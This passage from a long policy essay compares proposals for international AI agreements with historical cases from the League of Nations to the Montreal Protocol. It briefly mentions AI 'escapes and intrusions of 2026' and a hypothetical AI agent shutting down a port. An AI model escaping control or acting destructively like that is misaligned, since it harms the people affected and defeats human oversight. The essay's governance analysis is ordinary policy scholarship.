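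Leicht therefore expects governments to react to particular events, such as an AI-assisted pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue groups, or an arms race that becomes too expensive, as he thinks the naval race had by 1922. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and had American, Russian and Chinese support. He wants people to prepare short, modular texts, so that exhausted leaders at a summit could adopt parts of them.

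Events since then support his view of the United States, which has kept its dealings with China narrow. He looks less right about other countries. Dozens have joined WAICO or Pax Silica, which shows that many now take AI seriously, even if they mostly want access to it.

His distinction between preventive and reactive agreements is also hard to draw. He counts the Iran deal as reactive because everyone already knew what nuclear weapons could do, though its purpose was to prevent Iran from building one. By that standard, an AI agreement signed in response to the Medicare breach would be reactive too, even if it prevented something far worse. His argument is much stronger against broad treaties than against early ones.

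### Anger, blame and scale

Rules made after a disaster can be bad ones. Leicht cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany. But they took more than five months, about as long as governments needed for the Chernobyl conventions, so anger probably did more harm than haste. Drafts written in calmer times are a good remedy for haste, but leaders who want to punish somebody can ignore them.

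Haste causes its own problems. The Security Council's counter-terrorism rules of September 2001 did not define terrorism, which left governments free to use them against domestic opponents. Quick decisions also favour whoever already has a part in making them. After the 2008 crisis, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, poorer countries had little say in financial rules that affected them.

Rivals may also blame each other. If an AI agent from an American company shut down a Chinese port, Beijing would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and much of the evidence would belong to the company. Chatham House recommends joint investigations and cross-border teams of experts, but thinks it most practical to start among allies. That would help Britain and the United States agree on what had happened, but it would do little to convince China, which might reasonably suspect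 a team of American allies of protecting an American company.

The most serious risk is that the disaster is too big. To be useful, a crisis has to be bad enough to make governments act but mild enough for them to recover from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first major AI disaster has a 60% chance of being too small to change anything, a 30% chance of being the right size, and a 10% chance of being beyond recovery. If good rules follow half of the disasters that are the right size, waiting for a crisis has a 15% chance of success and a 10% chance of ruin. Better preparation, such as drafting treaties in advance, could raise the 15% to at most 30%, but it would not reduce the 10%.

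Small disasters might not help much either. Leicht thinks policymakers become harder to shock as they get used to AI's progress. They could get used to its accidents too. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call governance after a crisis second-best.

Governments can also agree in advance on much of what a crisis would probably produce. Between 1977 and 1982, before the Chernobyl accident, eleven European countries made agreements with their neighbours about nuclear accidents, most of them on early warning, exchanging information and sending help. The United States and China could decide now what counts as an AI incident, how soon they must report it, and who will answer when the other side calls.

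## Agreement on what had gone wrong

Most planners of the 1940s agreed on which failures they were repairing, an advantage that the usual list of five conditions omits. The League of Nations had not stopped the aggressors of the 1930s, and governments had deepened the Depression by acting against one another. The planners still argued about remedies, but they could reject many that had already failed. With AI, it is easier to decide what counts as an incident than to agree on why incidents happen or how bad they could get.

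### Lessons from the League

The League's Council and Assembly needed a unanimous vote on most questions, so every member had a veto. According to *Comparison with the League of Nations*, the UN's founders saw this as a mistake. They let all the UN's organs decide by some kind of majority vote, and kept the unanimity rule only for the five permanent members of the Security Council.

The League's enforcement had also been weak, because each member decided for itself whether to apply sanctions. After Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in October 1935, members restricted trade with Italy but left out oil, coal and steel. The Soviet Union, one of Italy's two largest oil suppliers, was willing to stop selling if every other supplier did too, according to Roberts's *A League of Their Own*. That never happened, and the League gave up its sanctions in July 1936. The UN Charter lets the Security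 Council order sanctions that bind every member.

The great powers' veto came from a different lesson. By the end of 1939 most of the great powers were outside the League, and a great power might leave again if a council could order it to act against its will.

The Soviet government had reached a similar diagnosis without American help. Roberts finds that it blamed the League's failure on the great powers' disunity and their weakness in the face of aggression. In the 1930s its foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, wanted to end the unanimity rule by letting three quarters of the League's Council make sanctions compulsory. But in 1944 the same government insisted on a veto, even in disputes to which it was a party. This was probably because it had expected to vote for sanctions against Germany or Italy in the 1930s, whereas by 1944 it expected to be outvoted.

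So even though the planners agreed on what had gone wrong, they still had to choose among designs. In his history of the veto, James finds ample evidence that people proposed other formats for the Security Council.

### Lessons from the Depression

Katzenstein and Kirshner write in *The Downfall of the American Order?* that the founders of the postwar economic order had the ruins of the old one in mind. In the 1930s governments had raised tariffs, devalued their currencies and restricted payments abroad, partly to shift unemployment onto their neighbours. Franczak writes that the planners saw these policies as a direct cause of economic collapse and war.

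Britain returned to the gold standard in 1925, at an exchange rate that many later thought too high, and left it in 1931. By the mid-1930s British economists blamed the return for the country's economic misery and linked the departure to its recovery. Keynes wrote that between the wars the world had tried "all the alternative false approaches to the solution".

The monetary plans tried to avoid both kinds of failure. Under the gold standard, a country that imported more than it could pay for had to cut spending and accept unemployment. When countries were free to devalue, they provoked one another. The IMF's founders therefore wanted stable exchange rates that countries could change under agreed rules, and a fund that would lend to countries while they adjusted so that they didn't have to put people out of work.

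### Ikenberry's economists

Years before *After Victory*, Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, argued that a consensus among British and American economists made the monetary settlement possible. A revised version, Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, sets out three points on which they roughly agreed:

- Currencies should be stable and convertible into one another, and changes in exchange rates should be subject to international agreement.
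- Countries with temporary deficits should be able to borrow from an international reserve, so that they could keep their economies growing.
- Governments should manage trade and flows of capital in ways that let each country pursue full employment.

This consensus helped because the first talks had failed. Keynes came to Washington in the summer of 1941 to negotiate Lend-Lease, and the State Department wanted Britain to give up its imperial trade preferences. Keynes complained that this would impose an "ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century". The British and American treasuries then shifted the talks from trade to money, where the economists on both sides thought alike. In September 1943 the British dropped their demand that creditor countries accept unlimited obligations. Lionel Robbins, one of the British economists, later described the rest of the negotiations as a compromise between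 essentially friendly negotiators.

The economists' ideas also appealed to politicians who disagreed with one another. Free traders liked the commitment to expanding trade, and supporters of economic planning saw a chance to manage the world economy on Keynesian lines. Ikenberry thinks the ideas' usefulness in building coalitions mattered more than the economists' authority.

For that reason he does not consider them a full "epistemic community", political scientists' term for experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whose knowledge governments trust. Governments had recruited these economists, who became a group largely by negotiating with each other. They shared a professional outlook and some lessons from recent history, but no tested theory.

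### Models from Latin America

White drew some of those lessons from the American loans to Latin America and the plan for an Inter-American Bank. The US Treasury began making these short-term loans in 1936, at his suggestion, to help governments whose export earnings rose and fell with harvests and prices. Helleiner writes in *Restoring the Development Dimension of Bretton Woods* that White's colleagues said his first draft plan for the IMF simply made this policy multilateral.

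White also led the drafting of the bank's charter, under which it was to lend for long-term development and guarantee private loans. Governments signed its convention on 10 May 1940, as the State Department's *Unperfected convention for the establishment of an Inter-American Bank* records, but Congress never approved it. Less than two years later, White included the same functions in his first draft of a plan for the World Bank.

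White had also learned about Latin America's problems. Wealthy people there moved their money to New York, so an early draft of the IMF plan would have forbidden members to accept deposits from another member country without permission from that country's government. Many Latin American governments had defaulted on foreign loans in the 1930s, so White proposed compulsory arbitration of international debts. Neither idea survived in that form, but Helleiner uses them to show that the Bretton Woods planners cared about poorer countries from the start.

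If Helleiner is right, the planners drew on more than the experience of the Depression in Britain and the United States. White could point to loans his department had made, which are better evidence than a shared opinion.

### Consensus or American power

In Ikenberry's view, American power and interests are probably enough to explain why the postwar economy was open to trade, but not why its rules protected full employment when the State Department wanted free trade. He therefore accepts only part of what a sceptic could argue, that the economists agreed because the United States was going to get its way whatever they thought.

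The best evidence for his view is the contrast between trade and money. The same two governments, with the same balance of power between them, failed to agree on trade in 1941 but agreed on money by 1944. The planned trade organisation later failed too. But trade and money also differ in other ways. Keynes thought it helped that his monetary plan was "so damn boring", since more people understood what they might lose from a change in tariffs than from a monetary plan. John Odell, commenting on the 1993 version, replies that some American interests still fought the monetary agreements vigorously.

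The consensus also arose partly because the people invited tended to share an outlook. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, distrusted bankers and hired economists who believed in the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reform. John Williams, a professor who favoured a more conventional monetary plan, soon dropped out of the main discussion group outside government.

In 1992 Ikenberry named two findings that would undermine his argument: that political leaders already had well-developed plans and hired experts to refine them, or that they would have reached much the same settlement without the experts. Morgenthau's hiring of experts is some evidence for the first. But he disliked Keynesian ideas about government spending, so he can hardly have had the whole result in mind when he asked White for a plan.

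Outside this small group, there was little agreement. The historian L. S. Pressnell, in another comment, describes a House of Commons debate in May 1944 that was so hostile to the United States that it sickened Keynes. Conservatives feared another 1925 and Labour feared another slump, so they agreed mostly on what to avoid. Keynes himself wondered for months after Bretton Woods whether Britain should accept the agreement. Parliament probably approved it more because Britain needed dollars than because the economists agreed.

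American power largely settled how much each country would risk, and the consensus shaped the purpose of the rules. Without the consensus, countries might still have reached a monetary agreement, but probably a different one. Agreement among experts is not enough on its own. Odell points out that many experts favoured more flexible exchange rates in the late 1960s, but governments did not adopt their schemes, perhaps because too few of those experts worked in government.

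### How the planners won support at home

Congress committed itself to the general idea of an international organisation before anyone asked it to approve a particular one. James William Fulbright, a first-term congressman from Arkansas, wrote a resolution of about fifty words in favour of "appropriate international machinery" to keep the peace. The 14 Democrats and 11 Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously, according to Time's *U.S. At War*.

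American Foreign Relations' *Bipartisanship* recounts that Republican leaders met on Mackinac Island in Michigan to work out their own position before the House voted. On 21 September 1943, only 26 Republicans and three Democrats voted against the resolution. The Dominion's *U.S.A. and World Peace* (1943) quotes a New York newspaper's claim that many representatives were still isolationists at heart and voted for it because public opinion was so strong.

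The Senate took longer. On 25 October, Connally (1943), in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, presented his committee's text, which favoured an "international authority with power to prevent aggression". The Moscow Declaration came out during the debate, and senators added its phrase about a general international organisation to the resolution. They passed it on 5 November by 85 votes to 5. *Post-War Security*, a newspaper report from that week, carried the headline "Mistake of 1919 corrected".

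Both resolutions were useful partly because they were vague. Neither addressed whether there would be a veto or how many troops the United States would send. A senator who had voted for the principle in 1943 would find it awkward to reject the whole idea in 1945.

The Treasury had a harder time getting Bretton Woods through Congress. Roosevelt and Morgenthau had put members of Congress on the American delegation, including senior Republicans from the committees that would have to approve the agreements. But Odell reports that in March 1945 the chairman of the House Banking Committee told Morgenthau that most of its members were against the bill. The Treasury hired a publicity specialist and helped journalists write favourable articles, including one in Collier's magazine called "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million shops urging people to contact Congress.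 By the middle of May, letters to Congress were heavily in favour. Morgenthau also accepted some minor amendments, and both houses passed the bill by more than two thirds.

Private groups did much of the publicity for the United Nations. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that the Woodrow Wilson Foundation posted 318,000 free copies of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals and nearly went bankrupt. Another group released a million copies of a cartoon brochure. Support for a founding conference was 60% after Roosevelt's speech to Congress in January 1945 and rose to 80% after Yalta. By April, 94% of Americans had heard of the San Francisco conference.

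Although Americans remembered the League and the Depression, the size of these campaigns suggests that officials and private groups still had to persuade them that these particular institutions were the answer.

### What people agree on about AI

Experts agree much more about the harm AI already does than about the worst it could do. The main attempt to summarise the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by governments at a summit in 2023 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, in January 2025, treated scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions as established harms. It found experts divided on whether people could lose control of AI. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

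A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 found a similar spread. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Some of these views must have shifted after the escapes and intrusions of 2026, but people can read those incidents either as early signs of loss of control or as ordinary security failures.

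A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, say that the report showed an urgent need for guardrails. They emphasise its evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They are not neutral observers, since their organisation proposed a panel of this kind to the UN. Still, these harms are very different from those that worry the drafters of MIRI's treaty. Both groups want international rules, but Hickok and colleagues would begin with human rights, while MIRI's drafters would begin with a limit on training compute.

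Americans are worried about AI, but not about one particular failure. In a 2025 Pew survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people who want rules for AI may want different ones, such as protection for children online or a ban on superintelligence. Americans polled in early 1945 had a specific plan they could read and judge, the Dumbarton Oaks proposals.

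The US government accepts only part of the experts' diagnosis. It agreed to an incident channel with China, so it takes accidents seriously to some degree. But Trump and his officials mostly describe the danger as China getting ahead, and they object to global governance of AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty members of the scientific panel, with the United States voting against. By contrast, in 1943 the State Department, both houses of Congress and the Soviet government all thought that the great powers had failed to act together and should do so next time.

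Someone who wanted to test American opinion could copy Fulbright by drafting a fifty-word resolution in favour of verified international limits on the most dangerous AI systems. The vote would show how many members of Congress accept the idea in principle.

### No League to learn from

Welles's subcommittee could go through the League's covenant article by article and ask what had failed. Nobody can do this for AI, because no international institution has yet tried to control it and collapsed. The nearest thing to a record of failure is the companies' voluntary safety policies, which provide some evidence about self-regulation but none about how inspectors or voting rules would work.

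People use analogies instead. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Each comparison suggests different institutions. If AI is like electricity, it needs technical standards and regulated suppliers. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, governments should worry about wages and working conditions.

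Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over the others, but people draw different lessons from it. Some conclude that AI needs an agency like the IAEA. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China concluded that the United States should race to get advanced AI first, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An important difference is that companies regularly release AI models for the public to use and improve, which no government ever did with nuclear weapons. Much of the harm from released models would come from what users did with them, and an agency that only inspected data centres would miss it.

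Having no failure to learn from has one advantage. Odell observes that public opinion tends to concentrate on preventing the last disaster. The UN's founders prepared for the great powers to act together against another Germany or Japan, but the great powers quarreled with each other instead. AI planners are free of that bias, though a nuclear analogy could give them a similar one.

### Panels, investigations and joint tests

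A scientific panel is the most familiar way to build a common diagnosis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, has governments approve its summaries line by line, so they can't easily deny the findings afterwards. But its full assessments are five to eight years apart, and several generations of AI models would be replaced in that time. The UN's AI panel is meant to report every year, which suits the subject better, but its members serve as individuals, so governments aren't committed to its findings.

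Scientists on a UN panel also have less direct influence than Ikenberry's economists had. White and Keynes could put a shared idea into their own governments' drafts, whereas the panel depends on officials reading its report. If Odell is right about why the experts of the 1960s failed, agreement among the staff of government AI institutes matters more than broader agreement among professors.

If governments investigated incidents together, they would agree more specifically on what had gone wrong. Civil aviation has a good model, which grew out of a convention that governments signed in Chicago in December 1944. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane can each send a representative. The investigators' job is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. Under a similar rule, Australia would have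 led an inquiry into the Medicare breach with American investigators taking part, and both governments would have worked from the same findings. A joint inquiry would be much harder to arrange between the United States and China, because a company's logs could reveal how its best models work, and either government might suspect that an intrusion was deliberate.

Joint testing avoids some of this trouble because the testers can choose a model that is already public. In November 2024, government AI institutes from several countries, not including China, jointly tested one of Meta's open-weight models. American and Chinese institutes could do the same with one open-weight model from each country, agreeing beforehand on the tasks and on what would count as a dangerous result. This would be a small trial, like White's Latin American loans. It would also fit the exchange on testing that Bessent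 said he expected from the Shenzhen summit.

Because the best models are not public, the two institutes would be jointly testing systems some months behind the ones that matter most. They would still learn whether they could get the same result from the same test. If they could, neither government could easily dismiss a worrying result as the other's propaganda, though Washington might still conclude that it should go faster.

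## Testing the conditions against other agreements

Six conditions, including agreement on what had gone wrong, may explain why governments adopted the plans of the 1940s, and all six held at once. Other agreements met only some of the conditions, which gives some idea of which ones mattered. The table compares the 1940s plans with three ambitious plans that failed and three narrower treaties that governments adopted. "Present" means a condition clearly held when governments had to decide. "Partial" means it held weakly, or only for some of the people whose consent the plan needed.

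| Case | Outcome | Shared enemy | Dominant state | Long lead time | Clear end point | Leading state's reasons to bind itself | Agreed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN and Bretton Woods, 1944–45 | Adopted | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| League of Nations, 1919–20 | US Senate refused | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| International Trade Organization, 1948–50 | Never founded | Partial | Present | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial |
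| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Adopted | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Adopted | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Present |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Adopted | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Present |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Germany was a shared enemy while Woodrow Wilson was planning the League, but it had stopped fighting a year before the Senate voted. By 1948 most of the countries that wanted a trade organisation feared the Soviet Union, though lower tariffs were not an obvious defence against it. Informed officials knew the American monopoly on atomic bombs would end but disagreed badly about when, so the Baruch Plan had a partial end point.

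The United States was only partly dominant when each of the three narrow treaties was signed. In 1922 it could outbuild any other navy, but Britain still had the largest fleet. By 1968 the Soviet Union was close to being equal to the United States in military power, and in 1987 western Europe made more of the restricted chemicals than the United States did.

### The League, seven votes short

The idea of a league was popular in the United States before Wilson took it up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* traces it to two Republicans, Theodore Roosevelt, who called for a "League of Peace" in 1910, and former president William Howard Taft, who led a campaign for a league from 1915. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that Wilson also recruited 150 intellectuals during the war to a group called the Inquiry, to prepare for the peace negotiations.

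The Senate quarrelled mostly over Article 10 of the League's covenant, under which members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against attack. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, thought this would drag the United States into other countries' wars. He proposed fourteen reservations, including one that preserved Congress's power to declare war. Britain and France indicated that they could accept the reservations, but Wilson refused any change. He travelled more than eight thousand miles in September 1919 to win over the public, and then had a stroke that disabled him.

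On 19 November the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39, and then without them by 53 to 38, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. Senators tried again in March 1920. On the 18th they approved, by 54 votes to 26, a reservation denying any obligation to defend other countries' territory (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*). The treaty with its reservations then won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of the two thirds it needed.

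Only about a dozen senators opposed the League in any form, so most of the 35 who voted no were Wilson's supporters, following his instructions. If seven of them had disobeyed him, the United States would have joined. Ikenberry seems right to blame the failure largely on Wilson. The case therefore shows that a popular idea, a victorious war and a president's backing were not sufficient, but it is poor evidence that any missing condition was necessary.

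The League began work in January 1920 and lasted for 26 years, although the United States, the strongest economy, refused to join. Other governments were thus willing to found a broad organisation without it, though the League turned out to be weak. The UN's planners addressed Lodge's objection in the Charter itself through the veto, which meant that the Security Council could never order American troops to fight against Washington's wishes.

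### A trade organisation that never got a vote

The International Trade Organization (ITO) had much better preparation than the League. American and British officials began discussing it during the war, and 53 countries signed the final text of its charter in March 1948, after a conference in Havana. The charter covered employment, cartels, commodity prices and foreign investment as well as tariffs.

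On 28 April 1949, thirteen months after the conference ended, Truman asked Congress to approve American membership in the International Trade Organization (Truman 1949). Congress never voted on it. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, explains that opposition at home led the administration to give up by the end of 1950. Protectionists thought the charter would let in too many imports, while some business groups that favoured free trade disliked its many exceptions. State Department papers show that officials were weighing the decision that November, when they were also worried about getting Congress to renew the president's power to make trade agreements.

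Britain then gave up as well. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, concluded that the organisation could have no real meaning without the United States. American dominance had helped to get the charter written, but it also meant that one legislature's indifference could end it.

A much narrower agreement survived. In October 1947, while the charter was still under negotiation, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a stopgap. Congress had already given the president the power to cut tariffs, so the American negotiators did not need another vote. Countries joined under a protocol that let their existing laws take precedence over many of GATT's rules. This made GATT easy to join but also weakened it. Still, as *From GATT to WTO* points out, the provisional agreement governed world trade until 1994.

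The ITO and GATT are the best comparison available because the same governments negotiated both in the same years, with the same balance of power and much the same view of the 1930s. The main differences were how much each agreement covered and whether Congress had to approve it.

### What Baruch proposed

In 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic bombs and factories under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI. Its account of the American side is better informed, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

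In Moscow in December 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, presented a plan partly written by Leo Pasvolsky, who had done much of the work on the UN Charter. The Soviets agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission more readily than Byrnes had expected. But according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they required the commission to answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly sided with the United States.

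Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, for a detailed policy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors could stop a country from using a civilian nuclear programme to make bombs. So they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would start far ahead of the others if the system collapsed.

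One technical weakness of the report was its plan to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that countries could burn it in power stations but not easily use it in bombs. Other scientists soon objected that this would not work well enough. The report also didn't explain what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. Zaidi and Dafoe think the omission was deliberate, because some people wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to keep them.

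Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made three important changes to the plan. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining, under licence from the authority. A survey of each country's uranium and other raw materials would come first. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

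Baruch presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. Truman had followed the lesson of 1919 by choosing somebody the Senate would listen to, but he soon regretted the appointment, and Baruch's additions made the plan harder for Moscow to accept.

### What the Soviet Union objected to

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

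The order of these steps mattered because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources early, while the United States kept making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building any.

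Inspection was an even harder problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure American officials would also have learned where Soviet atomic plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Soviet officials also expected Americans to dominate any international authority.

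The Soviet position softened in public that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council, where his veto would apply. But the Department of Energy records that in October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control. The public concession was probably meant mostly for foreign opinion.

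Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto over punishment for treaty violations, although Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought it made little difference. If a great power started building bombs in breach of the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, and a vote in the Security Council would hardly affect that decision. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

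He then pushed for an immediate vote. Time's *The Inflexibles* reports that a majority of the commission's twelve members opposed the rush, and that Baruch made his first concession in months. A newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says the commission approved his plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval had no effect, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the commission carried on until 1952, and that a much weaker body, the IAEA, followed in 1957.

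### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several sufficient causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up and had not expected Truman to give up American bombs either.

Many American officials weren't much more willing. They saw the bomb as a cheap defence of Europe now that most of the army had gone home, and they expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Two of the government's leading scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested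 its first bomb in August 1949. If more officials had believed the scientists, they would have had a stronger reason to bind the United States while it was ahead.

American dominance did not help much, because the United States had nothing to offer that Stalin wanted more than a bomb. Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have, such as less conflict in Europe and Asia, or two powers roughly equal in both conventional and nuclear arms that could have made symmetrical concessions.

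The plan's failure also did harm, because some Americans began to see its rejection as grounds for attacking the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot wanted to give Moscow a choice between accepting the plan and having its atomic plants bombed.

### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships he wanted each of the three to scrap or cancel, 66 in all. Within three months the conference produced a treaty that allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also paused the building of new battleships for ten years. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

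The countries that negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no common enemy, no approaching end point and little time for drafting. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* attributes the treaty mainly to cost, since the British could no longer afford the naval race and the Americans had little need for more ships. The United States could have built the world's largest navy, but Congress did not want to pay for it, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes was giving up ships that the country might never have had.

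Compliance with the treaty was also easy to check without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is too big to hide. Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers also helped Hughes by reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation.

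Naval competition continued. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the powers built more of them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had still lasted fourteen years, a respectable length of time for an agreement between rivals about their most important weapons.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Soviet government was just as worried, above all about West Germany. Ireland had been promoting a treaty to stop their spread at the UN since 1958, but the two superpowers made little progress while the United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germans. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two governments agreed fairly quickly. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts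 with the article on inspections left blank, and by January they had filled it in.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power. Countries that already had nuclear weapons promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline.

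This was possible because the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both gained from limiting everybody else. The treaty did not require either to admit the other's inspectors to its weapons plants, so it avoided the dispute that had ruined the Baruch Plan. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had a protector that kept it. Those that felt less safe could stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. China and France joined only in 1992.

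### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments doubted the danger for years. In September 1987 in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999.

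Governments had broadly accepted the diagnosis by then, before it was proven. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they confirmed that CFCs were the main cause only after the signing.

The costs were also bearable. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and American companies preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell in place of frontier models.

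The Montreal Protocol discouraged free-riding by barring members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It gave poor countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Members could also tighten the limits by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty. They soon moved from halving CFC use to ending it, and every member of the UN eventually joined.

### Whether any condition was necessary

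None of the five usual conditions was necessary for international agreements in general. All three narrow treaties succeeded without a shared enemy, a single dominant state or a clear end point. The naval treaty also succeeded without a long lead time, and the nuclear powers accepted only light limits on themselves in 1968.

Counting conditions does not help much either. If each condition scores two points when present and one when partial, the failed plans score 7, 7 and 5, and the narrow treaties score 5, 6 and 7.

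Agreed diagnosis looks more promising, since it was present in every success and only partial in every failure. But once a treaty exists, it is easy to think people had agreed all along. Somebody who emphasised the early popularity of a league, or Europe's long doubts about CFCs, could change either entry, and the pattern would no longer hold. It may also be easier to agree on the diagnosis of a narrow problem, such as battleships costing too much, than on why great powers go to war.

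Governments could also check each other's compliance with the narrow treaties without learning dangerous secrets, a shared feature that is not among the six conditions. Battleships were visible, CFCs came from a limited number of factories, and IAEA inspectors went to countries that had no nuclear weapons to hide. But under the Baruch Plan, inspectors would have most needed to see the places each side most wanted to protect. For limits on weapons, easy and safe verification may well matter more than most of the conditions people usually list.

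### Broad organisations and narrow treaties

Broad new organisations seem to need more of the conditions than narrow agreements do. The only broad organisations in the table that the United States joined date from the 1940s, when all six conditions held. Congress never accepted the trade organisation, but GATT went ahead in the same years. The Chernobyl conventions also fit the pattern, because they were narrow and governments adopted them within months.

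One reason is that a broad text gives more people something to oppose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each major provision has a 5% chance of provoking enough opposition to sink the whole agreement. A text with two such provisions has a 90% chance of surviving, while one with twenty has only a 36% chance. (Breadth can also help, because a government may accept a rule it dislikes in exchange for one it wants.)

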